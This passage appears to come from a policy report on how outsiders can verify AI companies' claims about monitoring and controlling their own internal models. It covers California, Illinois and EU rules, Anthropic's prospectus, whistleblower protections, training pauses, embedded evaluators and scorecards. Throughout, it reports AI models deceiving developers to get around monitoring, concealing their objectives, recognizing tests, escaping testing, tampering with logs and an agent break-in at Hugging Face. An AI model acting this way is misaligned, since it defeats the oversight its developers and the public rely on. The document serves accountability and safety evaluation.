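SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two would probably be exempt, because the company's central estimate supported it. The ban could cover a specific claim like "We monitor all our internal coding agents," because someone with the logs could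 show it to be false. A vague claim like "Our safeguards are robust" carries much less legal risk. A rater can therefore give a specific claim from 2026 somewhat more weight than the same claim from 2025, but should trust a vague one no more than before.

A violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the maximum penalty equals about eight minutes of that revenue. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. A lawsuit could still hurt a company much more than the fine, because the state could demand internal records that outsiders don't normally see.

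SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which is close to the definition of scheming, counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it probably depends on how one reads the conditions on deception.

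The public will see little of what companies report. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services may show those summaries only to staff who need them. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly report on incidents, but it will contain only anonymized, combined information. Companies can also redact the documents they publish. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of material they removed and why, and they must keep the original for five years. A rater can at least list those descriptions and check whether the redactions concern monitoring.

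Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

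Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text before the governor's signature), the auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make the fee depend on the result. Auditors get unredacted copies of what the company has published under the law, though the company may require them to read sensitive material on its premises and may limit their notes. The audit report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the company's own framework. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

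Readers would then have a signed outside opinion on whether a company did what it promised. But as with a SOC 2 report, a company audited against its own framework passes more easily if it promises less. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement doesn't start until a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and by then companies will be using very different models.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote the Code's requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" carry out model evaluations. Those evaluations reveal more about how a model behaves than about whether anyone inside the company would notice it misbehaving. Signatories must also notify the European Commission's AI Office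 of serious incidents and give it a detailed report on each of the riskiest models.

| | California's SB 53 | Illinois's SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Frameworks, reports on new models | The same, plus a redacted audit report | At most, summaries of frameworks and model reports |
| What only officials see | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | The same | Incident reports, full model reports |
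| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From 2027, with audits from 2028 | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the European penalty of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion, so on paper it is the only one of these penalties big enough to matter to a large AI company.

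No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under any of the three yet. The closest thing to a test case is The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Until an attorney general brings a case, a rater has to guess how strictly courts will read words like "materially" and "reasonable".

In November 2026, four nonprofits took a different approach and sued under California's general law against unfair business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, of breaking that law. The plaintiffs cite the Hugging Face break-in and reports that companies were investigating thousands of other cases in which models had acted without human intervention. These are allegations, and the suit seeks a court order, not damages. If it gets far enough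 for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, outsiders could learn more about monitoring than they would from a fine.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they began trading on November 19, 2026, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). A false statement about safety could now cost the company far more than any state fine. Under US securities law, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them. If the truth came out and the share price fell to 10% below what they had paid, their combined losses would be about $8.1 billion. Investors suing over other public statements, which might include a system card, generally have to prove intent or recklessness, which is much harder.

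This liability does not fully guarantee that companies are honest about scheming. A misleading statement creates liability only if it matters to investors, and a gap in monitoring that has not yet harmed the company might not. Securities law also punishes misleading statements much more readily than silence. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have been publicly traded for many years, yet the most detailed figures on monitoring coverage came from Anthropic while it was still private.

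Anthropic addressed misaligned models fairly directly in its prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. It warned that misaligned behavior in internal use could undermine that work, plant weaknesses in the company's systems or in the training of later models, or lead to models operating outside its controls. Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

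*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports another warning, that Anthropic might be unable to put adequate safety measures in place fast enough. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) notes that the company also disclosed models that had escaped testing.

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). This length is poor evidence of candor, because detailed warnings protect the company by making it harder for investors who lose money to claim that it hid a danger. A company would be wise to write that its models "could" act outside its control whether it had excellent monitors or none.

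The sentences about what has already happened are more informative than those about what could happen. For example, Anthropic states that its models have become better at getting around safety techniques, which fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor. A rater can also compare the "could" sentences with the record of incidents, since a company may mislead investors by describing something as a mere possibility after it has happened.

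Some observers expected the listing to make Anthropic less frank. The State of AI, a news site, argued that describing the danger as bluntly as the company's own staff do would give plaintiffs' lawyers, short sellers and hostile senators a useful document. Mowshowitz thought the filing did downplay the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and tended to treat alignment problems as ordinary ones. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that it said little about the risks to people other than investors. That is partly because a prospectus is written for investors, and a rater who wants to know about monitoring will learn more from the August risk report.

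A prospectus can be more useful for learning who holds power in a company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which outside evaluators might approach with a serious concern.

### What staff can say

Employees can contradict a company's claims from direct knowledge, so a claim is more credible if they are free to do so. SB 53 protects staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to being fired, the company has to prove, by clear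 and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway.

These protections don't cover telling a journalist or a nonprofit, so most raters won't hear what such employees report. Lawmakers also dropped contractors from the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis. An engineer who runs training jobs and sees an agent tampering with its logs might fall outside the definition too, though California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of illegal conduct. From 2027 the attorney general must produce an anonymized yearly report on what employees have disclosed, but outsiders probably won't be able to tell from it which company has a problem.

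Non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticizing a company, can make employees' silence uninformative. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but found that the company undermined it by actively enforcing such an agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. It found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. A rater should find out what a company's staff have signed before drawing conclusions from a lack of complaints. Owning shares is a subtler restraint, because an employee whose savings are in company stock loses money if people believe a public warning.

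The best-known case of someone risking money to speak freely about an AI lab is from 2024. Vox reported in May that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement terms or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's equity. His refusal was strong evidence that his distrust of the company was sincere, but much weaker evidence about any particular safeguard, since someone can distrust a company's leaders without knowing how well its monitors work.

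Public letters have a similar limitation. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies had "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in another California State Assembly analysis). In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Both letters show that many insiders are worried about the industry, but a rater can't learn from either which company is better prepared. Counting signatures by company would be a mistake for the same reason as counting incidents: a company whose staff feel free to sign would look worse than one whose staff are afraid to.

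Departures are hard to interpret because people leave for many reasons. Suppose 15% of the safety staff leave a well-prepared company each year and 20% leave a badly prepared one. In a team of 40, that is six people or eight, and chance alone could easily produce a bigger difference. What departing employees say matters more than how many leave. A journalist or regulator can check the claim "we stopped reviewing alerts at weekends in March", but "the company has lost its way" could describe a dispute over strategy.

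### Pauses and delays

Companies can also back their words by giving something up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training.) Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

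The cost of the pretraining delay depends on how much of the lost time Anthropic can make up. If the next model would raise revenue by 10% and arrives six weeks late, Anthropic would forgo about $770 million at its third-quarter pace. But smaller-scale research continued, so the company may make up much of that time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now leads, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If the revenue increase were also delayed by only two and a half days, Anthropic would forgo about $46 million.

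Outsiders also can't confirm that there was a six-week delay, because they never saw the original schedule. Large training runs are delayed for ordinary reasons, such as late chip deliveries, and a company could present such a delay as caution. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but a rater would need dated internal plans to rule it out.

A genuine, expensive delay for security reasons is good evidence that a company takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that its defenses are good. A company whose security is already adequate for its next model has no need to wait, so the delay suggests that the company found its defenses inadequate. To judge the defenses themselves, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic does with the six weeks and whether it had decided in advance what had to improve before training could begin.

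Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clearer example of an expensive act unrelated to scheming. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government had wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government then named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld that designation in September, as Nolan reported. Few companies would accept such losses just for show. A rater can conclude that Anthropic will sometimes put a principle ahead of revenue, but not that it would notice an agent corrupting its training data.

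After its July incident, OpenAI paused some training and much of its work on Astra, and began paying for more monitoring. This slowdown is more relevant to the question, but it followed a break-in that OpenAI's staff had been warned about, so it is better evidence of how the company responds to a crisis than of how well it had prepared.

| Action | Cost | What it shows about defenses |
|---|---|---|
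| Anthropic's six-week delay | Possibly a later model | Little, until Anthropic reports what it improved |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks without a new model's help on capabilities research | Something, if staff use the time to test the model and can extend it |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Lost or later sales | Nothing about scheming, since it concerns customers' misuse |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Two weeks on some work, longer on the largest run | That somebody could stop training when it was expensive |
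| OpenAI's extra monitoring | Computing power for as long as it continues | The most of these, though its catch rate matters more than its cost |

The 14-day wait would be easy to check from inside the company, because its logs record when staff first used a model for a given purpose. But the wait covers only capabilities research, so a new model could apparently begin other internal work at once. The wait is also an experiment, which Anthropic can end whenever it likes. In the same essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait.

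That contrast can be read cynically. A company that accepts a small restriction and asks the government to impose a larger one on everybody puts itself at little disadvantage to competitors, and may gain an advantage if the rules are harder on smaller rivals. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The announcement also came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a reputation for care may have been especially valuable. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would host outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

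The evidence for that reading is mixed. The six-week delay is a small unilateral step. Anthropic and OpenAI also stayed out of the tech industry's lobbying against the Illinois audit law, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, although large companies can afford audits more easily than their smaller competitors. Advocating caution can also hurt a company. Anthropic warned investors that its safety positions could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

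If a pause brings political or commercial benefits, a company with poor defenses also has reason to announce one, so Anthropic's announcement alone should barely change a rater's estimate. The announcement would be stronger evidence if Anthropic published, before training starts in January, which weaknesses it set out to fix and which remain. A rater doesn't need to determine Anthropic's motives, because a company can improve its monitoring for selfish reasons or waste a six-week delay despite being sincere.

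## How can a rater check a claim from inside the company?

Fines and lost sales may discourage a company from making false claims about its defenses, but checking whether a particular claim is true requires access to the company's records, systems and staff. Raters rarely get this access themselves. They read reports by evaluators who do, so they need to know how much an evaluator can establish with each kind of access.

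### From documents to a permanent desk

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What the evaluator still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reading internal documents | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion | That the documents describe the real systems |
| Testing a model remotely | What the model can do and how it behaves in tests | Nearly everything about the systems around the model |
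| Questionnaires with non-public answers | How the company says it uses and monitors its models | That the answers are true and complete |
| Working onsite | Whether a safeguard works on the live system | That it also works when the evaluators aren't there |
| Continuous presence | Whether safeguards keep working as models change | That the company has shown the evaluators all its systems |

A rater who only reads a company's documents can find flaws in its reasoning but can't detect false premises. METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument had this limit because it relied on the internal version of the company's report.

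Remote testing has usually meant testing a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The results are also harder to trust because models can recognize tests, and can do so without mentioning it in their written reasoning. For that reason, Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal calculations.

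A company can leave things out of a questionnaire, but it still has to make specific written statements that a later evaluator can compare with the logs. Onsite evaluators can make that comparison themselves. If a policy requires staff to review alerts within an hour, the evaluators can ask the reviewers whether that is realistic and then check the times recorded in the queue.

More access does not automatically justify more confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1, the lowest, reflected the best existing practice in January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for companies near the frontier. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the whole organization. The two higher levels, which rely least on the company's honesty, are not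 yet feasible.

A rater who relies on any review available today has to assume, to some degree, that the company did not deceive the reviewers. This assumption is safer when the reviewers used several sources, because a company that wanted to fool them would have had to falsify its documents, logs and employees' answers consistently.

### Four companies, one set of questions

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* combined questionnaires with remote testing of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. METR could read the models' unedited written reasoning, and the companies answered detailed questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

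METR organized its evidence around means, motive and opportunity. Testing a model helps assess its means and motive, but its opportunity depends on the company's monitoring and security, which nobody can measure by querying the model from outside. METR therefore relied partly on what the companies told it when it concluded that small rogue deployments were plausible but highly robust ones were not.

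The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But because companies could withdraw silently, a rater should infer nothing from the absence of xAI, which may have declined, withdrawn or never received an invitation.

The report is also a poor basis for ranking the four companies that stayed, because METR tried to avoid obvious comparisons between them. It came out about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

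### Working onsite

In March, METR found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic acted quickly on some of them, but METR's public account describes no formal procedure for handling any that Anthropic might have declined to fix. METR and Redwood Research's summer investigation at OpenAI found gaps in the records of what agents had done, but it did not test the wider monitoring that OpenAI has since introduced.

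Both exercises were small. A paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research center GovAI, lists seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle before a larger exercise.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring, limits on agents, alignment, other areas | At least the first three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees doing similar work |
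| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | If they can't stay continuously, on a schedule and after major events |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, confidentiality, independence and legal protection | Clear terms on all four, settled in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review happened, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
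| Who hears serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if both fail |

Evaluators may learn more from a continuous presence at a company than from a fixed visit, because the company may change its models and monitors days after a visit, and the visit may end with important questions still open. Regulators in other industries already do this. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each plant, and the main US bank regulator keeps staff inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may become too sympathetic to them, so Charnock et al. suggest having the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings periodically.

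Letting the company choose when to invite evaluators is the weakest option, because it may invite them only when it expects good results. Unannounced visits avoid this and give the company less chance to prepare, but they are difficult to arrange when evaluators need vetting and secure computers.

A notice that a review took place is almost useless to a rater because it doesn't include what the evaluators found. Charnock and colleagues warn that readers may still find it reassuring. They also want the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt, along with a plan and regular progress updates, so that readers can track a weakness from when it is found to when it is fixed.

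### Testing claims one at a time

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a company's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. This makes it harder for a company to answer a question about its monitors with good news about its model. The companion piece, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), names four claims that a company must be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

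1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion.

A single case could disprove claim 3, but no search of the logs could fully prove it. A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence if claim 4 holds, because a model whose reasoning escapes detection would leave clean logs even if it had misbehaved. Evaluators can test claim 4 with planted examples, and a rater should look at the result before giving much credit for claim 3.

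Apollo is trying this method in its pilot at OpenAI, with six people working for four months. That is about 24 person-months, compared with METR's three person-weeks at Anthropic. OpenAI has agreed to provide released and unreleased models, intermediate versions saved during training, its monitoring systems, and the behavior those systems flagged. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Apollo has already done so. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at a group called Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If Apollo's reports are inconclusive, raters will know that restricted access may be the reason.

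METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehavior that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR had also recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, and that the two had preliminarily agreed to another such assessment.

OpenAI gives assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, which falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is pleased that the program exists and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's promise. Anthropic's chief executive has promised evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal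 risk teams. When Anthropic publishes its terms, a rater can check them against that list.

### Are all internal agents monitored?

Suppose a company claims that it monitors all its internal agents. An onsite evaluator could check this in four steps.

The evaluator needs to define which sessions to count. A session is one run of an agent from start to finish. The evaluator might count every session in which a model used software tools on the company's computers during the first two weeks of November, including tests, training runs and agents started by other agents. A session might qualify as monitored if a monitor read its complete record within an hour.

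A true figure can mislead if its definition is narrower than readers assume. Charnock and colleagues write that OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, but its reasoning monitors were not running on the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in.

The evaluator's list of sessions must not come from the monitoring system, because it would leave out unmonitored sessions and every session on it would pass. Records of computing time, network traffic and the credentials that agents used are better sources. METR found that companies differ in how thoroughly they track their internal computing use, and a company that tracks it poorly may be unable to produce a complete list. The evaluator should report that as a finding. If the list is complete, the evaluator picks sessions from it at random after the two weeks have ended, so that nobody can know in advance which ones to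 monitor.

For each session in the sample, the evaluator looks for a matching entry in the monitoring logs and checks when the monitor read the session. The time matters because a company that has seen the sample could run its monitors on those sessions before handing over the logs.

If both sets of records are electronic, a computer can compare them in full, without sampling. Suppose the computing records list 40,000 sessions and the monitoring logs contain 39,000 of them. Then 2.5% went unmonitored. The evaluator still needs a sample for slower checks, such as whether the monitor received the whole record. Running a few harmless test sessions would also show whether new activity reaches the monitors.

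If an evaluator checks 1,000 random sessions and finds that monitors covered every one, the true failure rate could still be about 3 per 1,000. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 passes in a row would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A company that runs a million sessions a week could therefore have nearly 3,000 unmonitored ones, so it could not use this result to claim that outsiders had confirmed 100% coverage.

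The evaluator would need about 30,000 sessions without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000. If one session in the original 1,000 had failed, the limit would rise to about 4.7 per 1,000.

A random sample can also miss the sessions that matter most. If only 500 of the million sessions could reach model weights, a sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of including none of them. The evaluator should check all 500 separately, which is less work than the main sample and leaves no sampling error for that group.

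The published result should give the dates, the definition of a session, the source of the list, the number checked, the number that failed and the upper limit. It should also name any systems the evaluator could not examine. None of this would help an attacker much if the company closes the gaps before publication.

Even a perfect result shows only coverage. It doesn't show that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment or that the company can trust the monitors, which are often built from its own models. monika_j and Hobbhahn list these as separate claims.

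### How independent are the evaluators?

An evaluator with excellent access may still have reasons to go easy on the company, most obviously payment. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. Such help is less worrying than a fee because the evaluators can't keep it as income, but they may need it to finish the work.

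AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, rules out any reward that depends on the findings. It also rules out AI companies owning or governing their evaluators, or having other significant business with them. Goodfire's role at OpenAI is harder to judge because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a rater should still treat its work at OpenAI more as engineering help than as an audit.

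Publication rights vary considerably. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could keep a good deal of information from being published, because employees often know about problems that no document records. But if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so publicly.

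Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to OpenAI's right to request redactions. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. If the most worrying behavior appeared in one of them, the public would not learn of it from Transluce. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is a real safeguard but doesn't help a rater check the company's claims.

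A company can also influence the result by choosing the questions. In September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That time is reasonable if it has a deadline. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. METR is to set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has agreed to open up. Raters should read Transluce's list of refused requests before the findings.

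An assessor's hope of being invited back may matter more than any of these terms. METR acknowledges that it depends on strong working relationships with companies and that this gave it a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions in the *Frontier Risk Report*. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI can still reconsider it while Transluce writes its first report. A contract covering several assessments from the start would reduce that pressure. Raters can also look at what happened after earlier criticism. METR publicly faulted Anthropic's evidence in May, and Anthropic kept working with it, which is a good sign about both.

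Evaluators may also hope to work for the company, or may have worked there already. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organization being evaluated. Strict bans would be hard to sustain, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked at AI companies.

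None of these rules can guarantee independence, so having more than one evaluator helps. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to host several organizations and let them publish their disagreements. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Until such a body exists, raters have to check the auditors' work themselves.

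### Trade secrets and cost

Companies' most serious objection is that evaluators will learn their secrets. An onsite evaluator may overhear a conversation about an unreleased training method, and no contract can make them forget it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which makes it easy for companies to decline.

Charnock and colleagues argue that working onsite can be safer than working remotely, because the company doesn't have to send sensitive material or login details over the internet. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems. In patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on secured computers and can't take copies away. An evaluator who must wait before joining a competitor may even pose less risk than an employee who can join one immediately.

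This reply is convincing for most checks of monitoring. The coverage check above, for example, requires lists of sessions and times, not the company's training methods. The reply is less convincing for Apollo's claim about training incentives, because evaluators have to study the training itself. Charnock and colleagues suggest showing evaluators a random sample of training tasks, since the tasks are most valuable to a competitor in bulk.

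Companies also worry about lawsuits and embarrassment. Evaluators might discover that a monitor failed after the company had publicly praised it, and a court could demand their notes. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on a legal risk that its more secretive competitors avoid. That complaint is fair, and it is a good reason to require assessments of every company. It hardly justifies secrecy, since assessments are meant to find such failures.

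The money and staff time an assessment takes are the weakest objection for a large company. Staff have to arrange vetting, computers and supervision, and engineers have to answer questions. But much of this resembles hiring a few new employees, and standard contracts and a single liaison would reduce the work. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An assessment that prevented one such incident could save many times the money and time it took. The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to solve, because evaluators working inside one company can't do pre-release tests or research elsewhere.

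### Government testers

A government tester doesn't depend on a company for income, and a government can pass laws that compel access. In practice, governments have mostly tested models rather than companies' defenses. An early account by the UK AI Security Institute listed reasons to retest a model, such as a major update or a new way of drawing out its abilities. The institute's later work on monitorability is more useful to a rater because it measures how hard new models are to oversee, but it doesn't check whether a company's monitors are running. Like private testers, government testers who only query a model can also be misled if the model recognizes the test.

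The US government gives raters even less to use. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. So if a company says its model went through US government testing, outsiders can't tell what the testers looked for, what would have counted as failure, or whether they examined internal use.

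Access tied to release may also start too late. If testers got access 30 days before release, they could have started on Claude Mythos Preview on March 8, 2026, when Anthropic had already been using the model internally for 12 days. For GPT-4, the gap would have been about five months. A model the company never releases might not be tested at all.

Governments could make their test results more useful without revealing sensitive details. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes common reporting principles for companies, government agencies and independent evaluators, partly to let readers compare their results. For a claim about defenses against scheming, a government tester could at least publish the dates of its tests, the kind of access it had and whether it examined the company's live systems.

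## How do scorecards grade companies, and can they be gamed?

Most people will never read a report by evaluators who worked inside an AI company. They are more likely to see a letter grade in the news that summarizes hundreds of pages of evidence. Two scorecards from the summer of 2026 cover companies' defenses against their own models. The Future of Life Institute's index includes these defenses among many other subjects, while Guidelight AI Standards' August assessment covers almost nothing else.

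### From evidence to a letter

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. It used public documents, benchmark results and a survey that five companies answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each domain, deciding individually how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published the averages on the American college scale, where an F is 0 and an A+ is 4.3.

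Internal monitoring is one of four indicators in the "existential safety" domain. The others are the company's overall strategy, its technical safety research and its support for outside research. The institute doesn't publish a separate grade for monitoring. If all domains counted equally, as did all indicators within each domain, monitoring would make up one twenty-fourth of the overall grade. A company that went from no monitoring to the best imaginable would then gain about 0.18 points, less than the step from a C to a C+.

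Guidelight graded five companies from 0 to 5 on six practices:

- logging what agents do
- monitor efficacy, or how well the monitors work
- gated actions, which an agent can't take without approval
- circuit breaking, or cutting an agent off when something goes wrong
- third-party review
- a containment plan for a model that has escaped the company's control

The grades below come from Digital Matters' *An AI Containment Plan Is Held to a Lower Bar* (2026), which reproduces Guidelight's table. They are consistent with an average of six whole-number scores. For instance, a grade of 2.50 would be a total of 15 points out of 30, and 0.67 would be a total of 4.

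| Company | Institute, overall | Institute, existential safety | Guidelight, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | C+ (2.50) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | C+ (2.50) |
| Google DeepMind (Google for Guidelight) | C (2.01) | D | D+ (1.50) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | F (0.67) |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | Not graded |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | Not graded |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D- (0.83) |
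| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Not graded |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Not graded |

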